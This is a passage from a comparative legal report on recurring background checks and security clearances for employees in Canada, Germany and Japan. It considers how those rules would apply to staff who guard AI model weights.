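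Ontario's Divisional Court upheld the award in 2009. It also doubted whether the city could ever impose such a policy under Ontario's municipal privacy law, even for checks on reasonable grounds. Canadian HR Reporter treats this as a ruling that firefighters may refuse any check, but in the passage it quotes, the court only raises the question. In 2026, Stout still allowed checks for cause.

### Rules that an employer imposes alone

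Canadian arbitrators judge a rule that the union has not agreed to by a test from a 1965 award, *KVP*. The rule must be:

- consistent with the collective agreement
- reasonable
- clear
- known to the employees before the employer acts on it
- accompanied by a warning, if breaking it could lead to dismissal
- consistently enforced from the start

Arbitrators usually decide privacy disputes by judging whether the employer's rule is reasonable. They weigh the intrusion against the employer's need, a test that protects only unionized staff. They first used it for searches of employees' belongings, and generally rejected searches of a whole workforce unless the workplace had a problem with theft and the employer had exhausted less intrusive remedies.

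The Supreme Court of Canada endorsed this approach in *Irving Pulp and Paper* (2013). Irving had introduced random breath tests at its New Brunswick paper mill, selecting 10% of employees in dangerous jobs each year. The arbitration board found records of eight alcohol incidents at the mill in 15 years, none of which had caused an accident. In nearly two years of testing, nobody had tested positive.

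The Court restored the board's decision against random testing by six votes to three. The majority accepted that an employer in a dangerous workplace may test an employee after an accident or on reasonable suspicion. Random testing normally requires evidence of a greater risk, such as a general alcohol problem among staff. The dissenting judges thought the board had demanded proof of too serious a problem.

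Waiting for evidence of a problem is reasonable when early incidents are likely to be minor, but it is harder to defend for model weights, because the first incident could be the theft of the weights. The majority in *Irving* left some room for this argument, since it did not rule out all random testing in dangerous workplaces where nothing had yet gone wrong.

In 2020, Canada's nuclear regulator went further and ordered high-security sites to test staff before placing them in safety-critical jobs and at random afterwards. Six employees and their unions won an injunction from the Federal Court in January 2022 but lost the case there in 2023 and on appeal in 2024. According to Hamer (2024), the appeal court held that these workers have a "diminished expectation of privacy" about testing. In May 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal, according to Mondaq's *Random Testing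 Goes Nuclear*.

Because a regulator had ordered the tests, the judges asked whether the tests breached the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, not whether each employer had shown a problem at its own site. Lancaster House's *Federal Court of Appeal upholds pre-placement and random drug and alcohol testing* reports that the trial judge also stressed how unusual the nuclear industry is. Other employers have struggled to benefit from the decision. In July 2026 an arbitrator ruled against random drug testing at Toronto's transit agency (Wilson, 2026, *Random drug testing at TTC violates Charter*).

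### Seven-yearly checks at Hydro One

The 2026 Hydro One award is closer to an AI company's situation because it concerns staff with access to sensitive computer systems. Hydro One, Ontario's largest electricity transmission and distribution company, re-screened all its employees every seven years. The roughly 5,100 Power Workers' Union members there all needed a criminal record check and had to supply their driving record. The company also required credit checks for the 69% of them with access to critical parts of its business software.

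An industry standard with legal force in Ontario requires much less. It calls for an identity check and a seven-year criminal history check, repeated every seven years, and only for staff who can reach the computer systems that run the grid. The union accepted those checks.

Hydro One wanted more screening partly because the police and the intelligence service had told it in 2015 that a former student employee had recruited for Islamic State while working there. The company said its screening had since blocked 41 candidates, at least five of them high-risk, including some with links to China or Russia.

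Stout praised the screening of applicants but found the policy unreasonable for union members already on staff. Nobody had identified a member who had breached security, and most of the threats in the evidence came from outsiders or applicants. He also thought Hydro One had not shown why it couldn't restrict what each employee could open in the business software. He noted that an applicant who objects to a check can look for work elsewhere, but an existing employee may lose their livelihood.

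He limited the policy to staff covered by the industry standard and to cases where the company had cause for concern. Even staff covered by the standard do not have to provide a credit report unless the company has reasonable cause to suspect them. Hydro One may still verify every member's identity and address every seven years.

The company's evidence was weak partly because it was vague. Its security consultant described a long-serving employee who had passed the standard check in 2020 and later came under suspicion in a national security case. Fuller checks then revealed several risk factors. But the consultant did not give the person's job or say whether they belonged to the union, so Stout gave the case little weight. An employer that keeps such details secret may be unable to prove it needs the checks.

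Stout also drew on the case of Desjardins, a financial company where an employee who had passed the initial screening took personal data for 26 months. Canada's privacy commissioner found the company's screening acceptable but its access controls and monitoring inadequate. Stout took this as support for less intrusive measures. Desjardins itself also increased its vetting, and now renews security and credit checks every three years for all employees with high-level access.

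### Federal clearances

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Security Screening* (2025) has applied to federal employees since 6 January 2025. Every federal position requires at least "Reliability status", which involves checks of identity, background, qualifications, references, credit and criminal record. Higher levels add an assessment by the intelligence service and other checks. The "enhanced" levels are mainly for security and intelligence work.

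| Level | Full update | Minimum checks between updates |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Every 10 years | None |
| Enhanced Reliability | Every 10 years | Credit, criminal record and internet search every 5 years |
| Secret | Every 10 years | Credit and criminal record every 5 years |
| Enhanced Secret | Every 10 years | Credit, criminal record and internet search every 5 years |
| Top Secret | Every 5 years | Credit, criminal record and internet search every 3 years |
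| Enhanced Top Secret | Every 5 years | Credit, criminal record and internet search every year |

Employees must also report events such as an arrest or a significant change in their finances. If new information casts doubt on someone's reliability or loyalty, the department must begin a review for cause, the Canadian form of event-driven review. The department interviews the person and may suspend their clearance during the review. Before revoking the clearance, it must consider alternatives, such as a lower clearance level. It must also tell the person in writing how to challenge a suspension or revocation.

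A federal employee who refuses an update is in a much weaker position than an Ottawa firefighter. The department must suspend the employee's clearance and revoke it 30 days later if the employee still has not consented.

Unions fought the previous version of these rules, which dated from 2014. The Public Service Alliance of Canada (PSAC) objected to fingerprinting and credit checks for all employees, saying the government had shown no need for them. The Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada, which represented 35,000 scientists and professionals, asked the Federal Court in 2015 to suspend the rules while it challenged them. The court refused, according to Biometric Update's *Court refuses to stop security checks for Canadian government employees*.

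Prison officers challenged in court the use of credit checks to renew their Reliability status. In *Union of Canadian Correctional Officers v. Canada (Attorney General)*, St-Louis (2016) accepted that the officers had some expectation of privacy but dismissed the case, noting that the checks served security. The Federal Court of Appeal also ruled against the union in *Union of Canadian Correctional Officers v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2019). It held that the federal Privacy Act does not require the government to show that it needs the information, only that the information relates directly to the government's activities.

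This explains much of the difference between the two systems. The firefighters won because the city had to justify the intrusion, while the prison officers' union could not make the government prove that credit checks were necessary. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar necessity argument in *NASA v. Nelson*.

Federal vetting also has gaps. Roughly 7,000 airport workers with criminal records have received security clearances, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Canada's airport scandal puts spotlight on legalities of security clearances* (2026). A criminal record doesn't necessarily make someone unsafe, but the transport department admitted that its system, which screens for people who could endanger aircraft, cannot flag incidents involving organised crime. The figures emerged amid concern about corrupt airport workers putting passengers' luggage tags on suitcases full of drugs.

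### Yearly checks at a data centre

Suppose a private data centre in Ontario stores model weights for an AI company. Its 30 administrators have a union, and their collective agreement does not mention vetting. The operator announces yearly criminal and credit checks for all 30, and the union files a grievance. The result would depend on facts like these:

| Issue | Helps the operator | Helps the union |
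|---|---|---|
| Who is checked | Only administrators who must be able to copy the weights | Some of the 30 do not need that access |
| Past incidents | A serving administrator has tried to copy files | Incidents only at other companies, or only among applicants |
| Other safeguards | Access limits and monitoring are in place, and tests show what they miss | The operator has not tried them |
| Value of the checks | Earlier checks found serious risks that nobody had reported | No evidence that the checks reveal likely thieves |
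| Legal duty | A regulation or government contract requires the checks | Only a voluntary standard recommends them |
| Consequences | A transfer at the same pay, with a right to arbitration | Unpaid suspension and no outside appeal |

The operator would probably cite Linwei Ding's theft from Google. The union could answer that the theft happened at another company and that criminal and credit checks would probably not have exposed him. Hydro One similarly cited the case of a Hydro-Québec researcher accused of spying for China, but its argument failed.

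The operator's best argument is that it should not have to wait for a first theft before repeating police checks. A November 2026 decision makes it harder for an arbitrator to dismiss that argument by citing earlier awards. Canadian Pacific Railway had banned staff in safety-related jobs from using cannabis within 28 days of duty, and an arbitrator ruled against the ban. The Divisional Court told him to reconsider because he had relied on precedents instead of weighing the evidence from an 18-day hearing (Carolino, 2026, *Court rules in Canadian Pacific Railway's favour in drug policy case*).

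Judging by the existing cases, the yearly credit checks would probably fail. Hydro One's own consultant conceded that credit checks are rarely valuable by themselves, although some had revealed undisclosed second jobs. Criminal record checks would have a better chance because Stout accepted them for staff with access to critical systems, but those checks had a legal basis and took place every seven years. Under the federal directive, a Secret clearance permits administrative access to computer systems and requires criminal and credit checks only every five years. The operator would have to explain why it needs yearly checks.

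The data centre's operator could instead negotiate repeated checks with the union. Hydro One and its union had agreed that an employee who failed a legally required check would move to an equivalent job at the same salary. If the data centre's union accepted a similar arrangement, the operator would no longer be imposing the rule alone. If the centre handled sensitive federal data, its administrators would need federal clearances, and the government would set the intervals between checks. Without an agreement or a legal requirement, the operator could still check an individual administrator when it had reasonable cause, such as an unexplained attempt to copy the model weights.

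## Germany: data protection, works councils and repeated checks

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a German employer to have a legal basis for every check, even if nobody objects, whereas a Canadian employer has to justify repeated checks if its staff have a union that objects. In Germany, if the staff have elected a works council, the employer often needs its agreement too. German law requires repeated checks for airports and classified work, but no such law covers AI companies in general.

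### Why consent is a weak basis

Under the GDPR, consent is valid only if a person gives it freely, for a specific purpose, and can withdraw it at any time. According to the regulation's preamble, consent should not be the legal basis for processing personal data where there is a clear imbalance between the person and the organisation processing the data. Employment is a standard example, since an engineer may fear losing their job if they refuse to sign a vetting form.

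Section 26 of the German Federal Data Protection Act allows employees to consent to the processing of their data. In judging whether consent was free, courts must consider how dependent the employee is. Consent is more likely to count as free if it brings the employee an advantage, such as permission to use a work phone privately, or if employer and employee want the same thing. Re-screening usually offers an engineer no advantage beyond keeping their current job.

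The right to withdraw consent also complicates recurring vetting. If an engineer withdraws consent, the employer must stop the check and normally delete the data, unless it has another legal basis. An insider could therefore withdraw just before a check that might expose them. If the employer punished them for withdrawing, that would show that the consent was never free. In the United States, by contrast, federal law allows one signature to cover years of checks.

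### The other legal bases

A private employer can mainly rely on three other grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR:

- **The employment contract.** The check must be necessary to carry out the contract. Courts read this strictly, and most engineers can do their work without being re-screened.
- **A legal obligation.** A law must require the employer to process the data. A voluntary standard or a customer's wish is not enough.
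- **Legitimate interests.** The employer must have a genuine interest, need the check to protect it, and show that the employee's interests do not outweigh it.

An AI company could easily show a legitimate interest in protecting model weights. Showing that it needs a particular check is harder, because a court will ask whether access limits or a second person's approval would protect the weights just as well. The company's best case would be for asking a few employees responsible for the weights about second jobs and business ties to competitors. A court would probably reject a yearly search of every employee's finances.

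An employer needs more than a legitimate interest to ask about health, political opinions, religion, ethnic origin or trade union membership, because Article 9 of the GDPR gives such data extra protection. The American law on clearances lets agencies look for a "change in ideology", but a German employer that asked its engineers about their politics would almost certainly break the law.

Under Article 10, an employer may process data about criminal convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides appropriate safeguards. German employers cannot search the criminal register themselves, so they ask the person to obtain a certificate of conduct and show it to them. The certificate omits many minor first offences and most older offences.

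Employers can much more easily justify asking for a certificate when they fill a sensitive job than asking everyone for a new one every year. Petretto (2025), in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zur Öffentlichen Anhörung zum Gesetzentwurf der Bundesregierung*, told parliament that most companies can only ask for certificates at hiring and check existing staff against sanctions lists. She was speaking for the BDI, the main federation of German industry, which wants a law that permits more checks. Her claim that the GDPR forbids other checks without such a law is too broad, because an employer may still rely on legitimate interests for some questions, but it fairly describes the risk with criminal records.

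### What remains of section 26

Article 88 of the GDPR lets member states write more specific rules for employee data. Germany did so in section 26 of its Federal Data Protection Act. The section's first sentence allows employers to process data where necessary to hire someone or to carry out or end their employment. For years this was the usual legal basis for checks on staff.

In March 2023 the EU Court of Justice undermined that sentence in case C-34/21. Teachers' representatives in the state of Hesse had objected to live video lessons held without the teachers' consent, and the state relied on a provision of its own law nearly identical to section 26. The Court held that national rules of this kind must contain specific safeguards for employees' dignity, interests and rights. A rule that merely repeats the GDPR's general conditions does not qualify, and national courts must disregard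 it unless it meets the GDPR's separate requirements for laws that create a legal basis.

The ruling did not strike down section 26, but employers can no longer safely rely on its first sentence, so they now usually cite Article 6 of the GDPR directly. This makes little difference to a modest check, because employers already had to show that the check was necessary. It matters more for criminal records, because Article 10 requires a law that authorises the processing, and the first sentence of section 26, which most employers would have cited, is now doubtful. A government draft of October 2024 would have replaced section 26 with a full law on employee data, but it lapsed when the governing coalition collapsed.

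Section 26 also allows an employer to investigate an employee if documented facts suggest that the person committed a crime at work and the investigation is proportionate. Google had such facts when it discovered Linwei Ding's new uploads in December 2023. A German employer in the same position could have searched his network history, so the law permits event-driven reviews much more readily than routine re-screening.

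### What the works council can block

Employees can elect a works council in any German workplace with at least five permanent staff. The council represents everyone except senior executives, whether or not they belong to a union. Under the Works Constitution Act, the employer needs its agreement for several measures that a vetting programme would include:

| Part of the programme | Provision | What it covers |
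|---|---|---|
| Reporting rules | Section 87(1) no. 1 | Rules on how employees behave at work, such as a set procedure for reporting colleagues |
| Monitoring software | Section 87(1) no. 6 | Technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, even if the employer has another purpose |
| Vetting form | Section 94 | Standard questions about employees, including questions an interviewer reads aloud from a list |

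The works council has no say under section 87 on matters that a statute settles. For example, it can't veto a check that the law requires for an airport worker, much as an American union can't bargain away a check that a regulation requires.

If the employer and works council cannot agree, either may call in a conciliation board. The board has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair, whom a labour court appoints if the sides cannot agree on one. Its decision takes the place of an agreement. A works council can therefore delay and narrow a questionnaire but cannot always prevent it.

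An employer that goes ahead without the works council's agreement risks a court order to stop. Employees may also refuse to answer a questionnaire the council has not approved, and the employer may not punish them for refusing. However, a breach does not automatically prevent the employer from using the results in court. In 2023 the Federal Labour Court let an employer use openly recorded video of an employee's deliberate misconduct, even if the recording had not fully complied with data protection law.

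The usual solution is a works agreement, a written contract between employer and council that binds the whole workforce. Under Article 88 of the GDPR, such an agreement can be a basis for processing data. A good agreement on recurring vetting would state which jobs it covers, what questions are asked, who sees the answers and when the answers are deleted.

The works council cannot waive employees' rights under the GDPR. In December 2024 the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-65/23 that data processing under a works agreement must still meet the regulation's general requirements, including necessity, and that courts must be able to review this fully. An agreement for yearly criminal record checks would settle the dispute with the council, but an individual engineer could still challenge the checks.

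### Checking staff against sanctions lists

The clearest decided case on re-checking existing staff concerns one of the least intrusive checks, comparing employees' names with the EU's anti-terrorism lists. EU law forbids anyone to make money available to people on these lists, including wages. Many companies therefore run the comparison automatically, according to *Sanction list screening of employees is permissible*, an article by the German law firm Gleiss Lutz.

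A works council argued that software for checking employees' names against a list was a form of monitoring, so the employer needed the council's agreement to use it. The first court ruled in August 2013, and the final decision came more than four years later, in *Mitbestimmung bei automatisiertem Namensabgleich* (2017) by the Bundesarbeitsgericht, or Federal Labour Court. It held that the council had no right of agreement under the rule on monitoring technology. A match shows only that a name is on a list, not anything the employee has done.

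The Bundesarbeitsgericht had taken a broader view of monitoring a year earlier, in *Mitbestimmung bei Einrichtung und Betrieb einer Facebookseite* (2016). An employer's Facebook page let visitors post comments about staff conduct and performance. The court treated this function as monitoring technology and required the works council's agreement.

Most tools that would help protect model weights are more like the Facebook page. Software that flags large downloads or unusual working hours reveals what employees do, so the works council must agree to it. The 2017 ruling helps an employer only if the check produces no information about employees' behaviour. Even then, the employer needs a basis for the check under data protection law.

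Some employers negotiate works agreements on screening staff against sanctions lists anyway. The Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, a foundation close to the trade unions, studied five of them. The agreements were meant to create a basis in data protection law, prevent hasty suspicion and help wrongly suspected employees clear their names. The last two aims would be useful in any vetting programme, since a wrong match can damage an employee's reputation even after the company corrects it.

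### Airport staff

German authorities have much wider statutory powers over airport staff. Section 7 of the Bundestag's *Luftsicherheitsgesetz* (Aviation Security Act, 2005) requires a reliability check on anyone who needs more than occasional access to an airport's security area for work. The section also covers staff of airlines, air traffic control, maintenance firms, cargo and cleaning companies and suppliers, according to *Auszug aus dem Luftsicherheitsgesetz (LuftSiG)* (2017), an extract published by the employers' association Nordmetall.

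The aviation security authority, usually part of a state government, carries out the check. It asks the police and the domestic intelligence service for information and gets an unrestricted extract from the criminal register, which shows more than the certificate an ordinary employer may see. The employer does not see the underlying files. A fine of at least 60 days' income for an intentional offence in the previous five years normally counts against the person, and serious crimes count for ten years.

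The result is valid for five years, after which the person must apply again. But for the most sensitive access, EU aviation security rules require states either to review people's reliability continuously or to repeat the check at least every 12 months. Germany relies on continuous reporting. The police and other authorities that took part in a check must tell the aviation authority if they later learn something relevant. This resembles the FBI's Rap Back service, except that it covers intelligence as well as arrests.

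The authority can also open an event-driven review. In August 2026, the Bavarian higher administrative court considered the case of an airport worker who had provisionally lost access because of information suggesting alcohol dependence or regular abuse (VGH München, 2026). The authority had not heard the worker first. The worker went to court in urgent proceedings, where one issue was whether the authority could make up for the missed hearing while the case was under way. The case shows that access can end quickly under the Act and that a court can examine the decision in time to make a difference.

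One authority does not always accept another's checks. Until 2020, the Act allowed authorities to skip the reliability check for people who had already passed an equivalent one. Parliament then removed that power. According to a bill published by the Bundesrat (2025), the upper house, the exemption for police and customs officers has had no basis in the Act since then.

### Security clearances and sabotage protection

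The Security Clearance Act covers people who handle classified information, including staff of private contractors. It also covers "sabotage protection", which means vetting people in sensitive posts at facilities that are vital to the population or to defence. A government ordinance lists those facilities, so a company cannot opt in on its own.

The Act sets three levels of check. The lowest mainly involves searches of official records. The middle level normally extends the check to the person's spouse or partner, and the highest adds interviews with referees and others. A reform act, the *Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Sicherheitsüberprüfungsgesetzes und zur Änderung beamtenrechtlicher Vorschriften* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), tightened the rules from 16 January 2026.

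| | Airport staff | Classified work | Sabotage protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled repeat | Every 5 years | New or updated form normally every 5 years; full repeat normally every 10 years at the highest level | New or updated form normally every 5 years |
| Between repeats | Authorities report new information | The person must report certain events at once | The person must report certain events at once |
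| Who decides for a private company's staff | Aviation security authority | Usually the federal economics ministry | The federal ministry responsible for the facility |
| Where to appeal | Administrative court | Administrative court | Administrative court |

The reform moves the system closer to continuous vetting, but relies more on self-reporting than on databases. Anyone who has submitted the form must report contacts with foreign intelligence services, links to criminal, terrorist or extremist groups, insolvency or debt enforcement, and criminal or disciplinary proceedings. They must also report any of these that they learn about a partner included in the check. The duty lasts until they leave the sensitive work.

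Investigators may now search public websites and social media to the extent necessary. The old search rules still apply to checks for which the person signed the form before 16 January 2026. Agencies must normally use electronic reminders to meet the deadlines for repeats. For certain soldiers in highly sensitive posts, the reform halves the intervals to 30 months for the form and five years for the full check.

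The reform also raised sabotage protection checks to the middle clearance level. Operators of vital facilities must report their sensitive posts within a year or face a fine of up to €50,000. They may not put anyone in such a post until the ministry has cleared that person. An operator can make an exception for up to eight weeks if a vetted colleague accompanies the person constantly, similar to the escorts in the SL5 Standard.

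A private employer normally learns only whether it may use the person for sensitive work. The authority withholds the reasons unless the employer needs some of the information to protect secrets. This arrangement protects the employee's privacy and is close to the one Just Security suggested for American AI companies.

The person being vetted has more protection than under the American suggestion. Before finding a security risk, the authority must let them comment on the relevant facts in person, or in writing if an oral hearing would endanger the officials. It may also set conditions instead of refusing clearance. If doubt remains, security takes priority, as in the United States. An administrative court can check whether the authority got the facts or the law wrong, but it leaves the prediction about the person's future conduct largely to the authority.

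Losing a clearance does not automatically end the job. The employer must look for other suitable work and consult the works council before any dismissal, and the employee can challenge the dismissal in a labour court. One worker may therefore have cases in two courts, one about access and one about the job.

The domestic intelligence service carries out about 60,000 clearance checks a year, including first checks and repeats, for some 120 federal bodies and for industry, according to testimony by its representative, Hallmann. A committee report of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, put the extra cost of the reform at up to €22.565 million a year, mostly for internet searches and sabotage protection. This would be up to about €376 per check, but the true figure should be lower because the sum also covers the military and foreign intelligence services, which vet people too.

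Companies complain more about delay than about cost. Bitkom, the digital industry association, reports in *Verteidigungsfähigkeit braucht praxistauglichen Geheimschutz* (2026) that checks often take several months, that authorities do not always accept one another's results, and that high failure rates make staffing hard to plan. As an industry association, Bitkom has an interest in faster checks. A high failure rate could also mean that the checks find problems the employers had missed.

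### Can a data centre ask the state for checks?

As of late 2026, operators of data centres and cloud services have no general right to run similar checks in Germany under either of the two 2022 EU directives they might rely on.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2557* (2022) protects critical entities, such as power companies and hospitals, against sabotage and other disruption. Its Article 14, *Background checks* (2022), requires member states to set conditions under which a critical entity may ask for checks. The checks can cover people in sensitive roles and people with direct or remote access to the entity's premises, information or control systems. Data centre administrators would fit that description well.

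However, Article 8 of the directive, *Critical entities in the banking, financial market infrastructure and digital infrastructure sectors* (2022), exempts those sectors from the chapter containing Article 14. Digital infrastructure includes data centres and cloud services. A member state may choose to set stricter rules.

Germany's law on critical facilities, the KRITIS-Dachgesetz, took effect on 17 March 2026. Under the *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2022/2557* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), operators in information technology and telecommunications must register their critical facilities but are exempt from the main protective duties. For operators that do have those duties, the law mentions "appropriate" security management for staff and outside workers but creates no procedure for requesting a background check.

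In its bill, published by the Bundesrat (2025), the government justified the exemption by arguing that the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, already imposes at least equivalent duties on digital companies. That may be true of fences, power supplies and incident reports, but not of background checks, because NIS2 has no counterpart to Article 14. A cloud provider must manage risks from its own staff but cannot ask the police to help under either directive.

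The *EU Directive on Cybersecurity* (NIS2, 2022) requires companies to address "human resources security". A 2024 European Commission regulation adds detail for cloud services, data centres and some other digital businesses. These businesses must verify a person's background before the person starts a role, where the role makes this necessary and as far as feasible. They must also review their vetting policy at planned intervals, but the regulation sets no interval for re-screening staff.

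This gives a cloud provider a better legal argument for initial screening than an ordinary employer has, because the provider can cite a legal obligation. The regulation still requires the checks to follow other applicable laws, so it probably would not justify yearly criminal record checks under Article 10 of the GDPR.

The German law implementing NIS2 has been in force since 6 December 2025 and covers about 29,500 companies, according to Gleiss Lutz. In the listed sectors, obligations generally start at 50 employees, or at a turnover and balance sheet of more than €10 million each, according to a guide to the law from the solar industry's association (BSW, 2026). Companies with at least 250 employees, or a turnover above €50 million and a balance sheet above €43 million, are in the higher category.

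A facility usually counts as critical if it serves at least 500,000 people, and the government expects about 1,700 facilities to qualify. Schmidt (2026), in *Das KRITIS-Dachgesetz*, reported in June that the interior ministry had not yet issued the ordinance setting out the details, so the older rules still applied. *KRITIS Ordinance*, an article by the law firm CMS, describes a draft that covers information technology among other sectors. The ordinance will determine who must register, but it cannot give digital companies the power to request checks, because the law itself does not give them that power.

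### Where an AI developer stands

Neither directive lists AI developers as such. A developer that sells access to its models over the internet may count as a cloud provider, depending on how it runs the service. If it trains models in its own data centre for its own use, the building does not count as a data centre service under NIS2. A commercial data centre that stores the same weights for a customer would be covered, because the rules depend on the service a company sells.

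Developers can still have staff vetted by the state through classified contracts. A company that works on secret projects for the German armed forces would need clearances for the staff involved, and the government would decide how often to repeat the checks. The clearances would not cover colleagues who have access to the company's commercial models but do no classified work.

For everyone else, the developer has to build a programme from the checks that data protection law and the works council allow. Signing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does not change this, because a voluntary code is not a law that authorises the use of criminal records. The likely position for a custodian of model weights in Germany is as follows:

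| Repeated check | Data protection law | Works council |
|---|---|---|
| Name against EU sanctions lists | Good prospects | No veto under the monitoring rule |
| Form about second jobs and business ties | Good prospects if short and limited to custodians | Must agree |
| Search of company access logs | Good prospects if limited; easier after a documented suspicion | Must agree to the software |
| Certificate of conduct | Doubtful without a specific law | Probably must agree to a standard procedure |
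| Credit report | Poor prospects as a routine check | Must agree to standard questions about finances |
| Police or intelligence files | Not available without a statute | No role once a statute requires the check |

Germany permits some of the more useful checks. A German employer that had agreed on log searches with its works council could have found uploads like Ding's. It would have had more difficulty detecting an engineer recruited by a foreign state who left no trace in the company's systems.

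Petretto's federation wants a law that would let more companies have staff in critical jobs checked, perhaps modelled on the rules for aviation or nuclear plants. The company would pay a fee. Such a law could give AI developers a secure legal basis, fixed intervals between checks and a decision that employees can challenge in court. It would also increase the number of people being checked, when companies already wait months for an answer.

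## Japan: consent-based clearance for company staff

Since 16 May 2025, the Act on the Protection and Utilization of Critical Economic Security Information has allowed the Japanese government to vet employees of private companies for access to economic secrets, but only if the employee agrees. A clearance lasts ten years. The main dispute is whether employees can freely refuse when a job or promotion may depend on their consent. European regulators have the same doubt, so they treat consent at work as a weak basis for checks.

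### What the Act covers

Japan already had clearances under a 2013 law on state secrets. The new Act adds a lower, "confidential" tier for economic security, according to the Japanese law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2024). Tomoatsu Koarai, who worked in the office that prepared the Act, explains in *重要経済安保情報の保護及び活用に関する法律の概要* (2024) that clearance is part of a system for protecting government secrets, not a qualification that people can seek for its own sake.

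The *Act on the Protection and the Utilization of Critical Economic Security Information* (Japanese Law Translation, 2024) covers only secrets about essential public services or the supply chains of critical products, including software. A government agency may designate such information only if it is not public and a leak could harm national security.

Some AI work could qualify under the Act. The Asia Business Daily's *Only Those Who Pass Evaluation* lists AI among the affected sectors, with electricity, telecommunications, finance and semiconductors. The Cabinet's standards for applying the Act, published by the Cabinet Office (内閣府), include research on innovative technologies in which Japan leads or hopes to lead.

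A company's own model weights would normally fall outside the Act. If a company gives information to an agency and the agency designates it, the company's staff can keep using their own copy without clearance. An agency can cover research results from the start only if it arranges the research and the company agrees beforehand. An AI company that trains a model for its own business therefore cannot use the Act to have its engineers vetted.

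Nine agencies made 20 designations in 2025, according to 内閣府's *重要経済安保情報の指定及びその解除、適性評価の実施並びに適合事業者の認定の状況に関する報告* (2026), the government's first annual report to the Diet, Japan's parliament, on the Act. The designated information includes information on quantum technology from a foreign government and an analysis of the landing stations for submarine cables. The economy ministry's two designations concern trade controls and the analysis of technologies that need protection, and neither description mentions AI.

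### From a list of names to a decision

A company cannot start the process by itself. An agency must first decide that the company needs particular information, then approve the company and normally sign a contract with it. The Cabinet Office explains the conditions in its guidelines for companies, 内閣府's *重要経済安保情報保護活用法の運用に関するガイドライン（適合事業者編）* (2025). The agency looks for foreign influence through shareholders and directors, and inspects the rooms where staff will use the information. The aptitude assessment, as the Act's vetting of individuals is often called in English, then works as follows:

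1. The company lists the employees it expects to handle the information. It can include temporary agency workers and people it is hiring for that work. Someone at the company, who may be the employee's own manager, explains the assessment and asks for consent to put the employee on the list.
2. The agency decides who on the list needs an assessment. It sends those people a notice of what the investigation will cover and asks them to consent to the assessment and to enquiries with outside bodies.
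3. The employee sends a questionnaire directly to the investigators, who normally work for the Cabinet Office. A manager or personnel officer who knows the employee's work fills in a separate form.
4. If anything remains unclear, investigators can interview the employee, question colleagues and acquaintances, or request records from employers, public offices and private organisations.
5. The head of the agency decides whether to clear the employee.

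The employee can withdraw consent at any time before the result arrives, and the agency must then stop the investigation. It covers seven topics. Staff who pass must report changes in their circumstances, most of which fall under one of these topics.

| Topic of the investigation | Change to report afterwards |
|---|---|
| Links to foreign spying, sabotage or terrorism, including details of family | Marriage to a foreign national, or another major change in foreign ties |
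| Criminal and disciplinary record | An arrest or other police action over a crime; conduct that could lead to disciplinary action |
| Misconduct in handling information | A breach of information rules |
| Drug misuse | Illegal or improper possession or use |
| Mental disorders | Symptoms that may seriously impair judgement or self-control |
| Moderation in drinking | Drunken fights, or drinking that disrupts work |
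| Credit and finances | Signs of money trouble, such as a court order seizing wages |

A final category covers anything else that casts doubt on whether the person can keep the information secret.

Investigators collect the names, birth dates, addresses, and past and present nationalities of the employee's partner, parents, children and siblings, and of the partner's parents and children. The Act requires the employee's consent but not that of these family members. Investigators may not look into beliefs, religion, or lawful political or union activity.

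The agency head considers how serious any problem was, when and why it happened, how old the person was at the time, and whether it could recur. As in the United States, the agency must refuse clearance if doubt remains after a full investigation.

An employee who fails receives the reasons, unless they have asked not to. The agency may leave out details that would reveal its sources or methods. The company learns only whether the employee passed, failed, refused or withdrew, or that the agency stopped the process because the employee no longer needed access. The company is not allowed to ask to see the questionnaire or press the employee for the reasons.

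### What an employer may do with the result

Article 16 of the Act forbids employers to use a result or a refusal for any purpose except protecting the designated information. The Cabinet Office gives examples of where the limits lie:

| Employer's action | Position under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Keeping someone who failed off the planned secret work | Allowed |
| Withdrawing a job offer for secret work after the person fails | The Act does not prevent it, but a court may find it unlawful |
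| Paying cleared staff an allowance | Allowed if it reflects the difficulty and responsibility of the work, not the clearance itself |
| Dismissing, demoting or marking down someone because of the result | Forbidden |
| Pressing someone to take part, or asking why they refused to go on the list | Forbidden |

Employees can complain in writing to the agency that assessed them. The agency must give the complaint to officials who did not work on the employee's investigation, but it is still reviewing its own decision. It may have to repeat the assessment. Neither the agency nor the employer may punish an employee for complaining.

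Under the guidelines, companies should keep a record of a pass for ten years and of any other result for one year, and no longer. Agencies generally keep assessment files for ten years, or for three if the person refused or withdrew consent.

The Act punishes leaks much more severely than misuse of vetting results. Someone who deliberately leaks designated information they handle at work faces up to five years in prison. The Act sets no criminal penalty for an employer that misuses a result, although the agency can name the company publicly or cancel its contract, and the employee can sue.

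### Whether employees can freely refuse

The Japan Federation of Bar Associations opposed the plan in January 2024, before the government submitted its bill. It objected to extending a secrecy system with heavy penalties and raised privacy concerns. The Japanese Communist Party voted against the bill. The largest opposition party, the Constitutional Democratic Party, supported it after amendments that included the yearly report to the Diet.

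Rengo (連合), Japan's largest union confederation, accepts the Act's purpose but has asked for strict protection against rights violations and unfair treatment. Its policy, *重要経済安保情報保護活用法の施行を踏まえた労働組合の取り組みについて* (2025), treats proper use of the Act at each workplace as a task for unions. A Rengo official also sits on the government's advisory council for the Act.

Members of that council worried that companies would explain the assessment in different ways when asking for consent. In *運用基準の補足として今後定めていくもの* (2024), the Cabinet Office (内閣府) promised guidance with a common explanation. It also acknowledged that job applicants could be left in an insecure position while they waited, because nobody can predict how long an assessment will take.

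The government relies mainly on the ban on coercion and misuse to keep consent free. The ban protects an employee whose employer openly demotes them for refusing consent. It helps less if the best projects, and the promotions that follow, go to people who can do secret work. The employer may keep an uncleared employee off those projects, and the employee would struggle to prove that a later promotion decision depended on the refusal.

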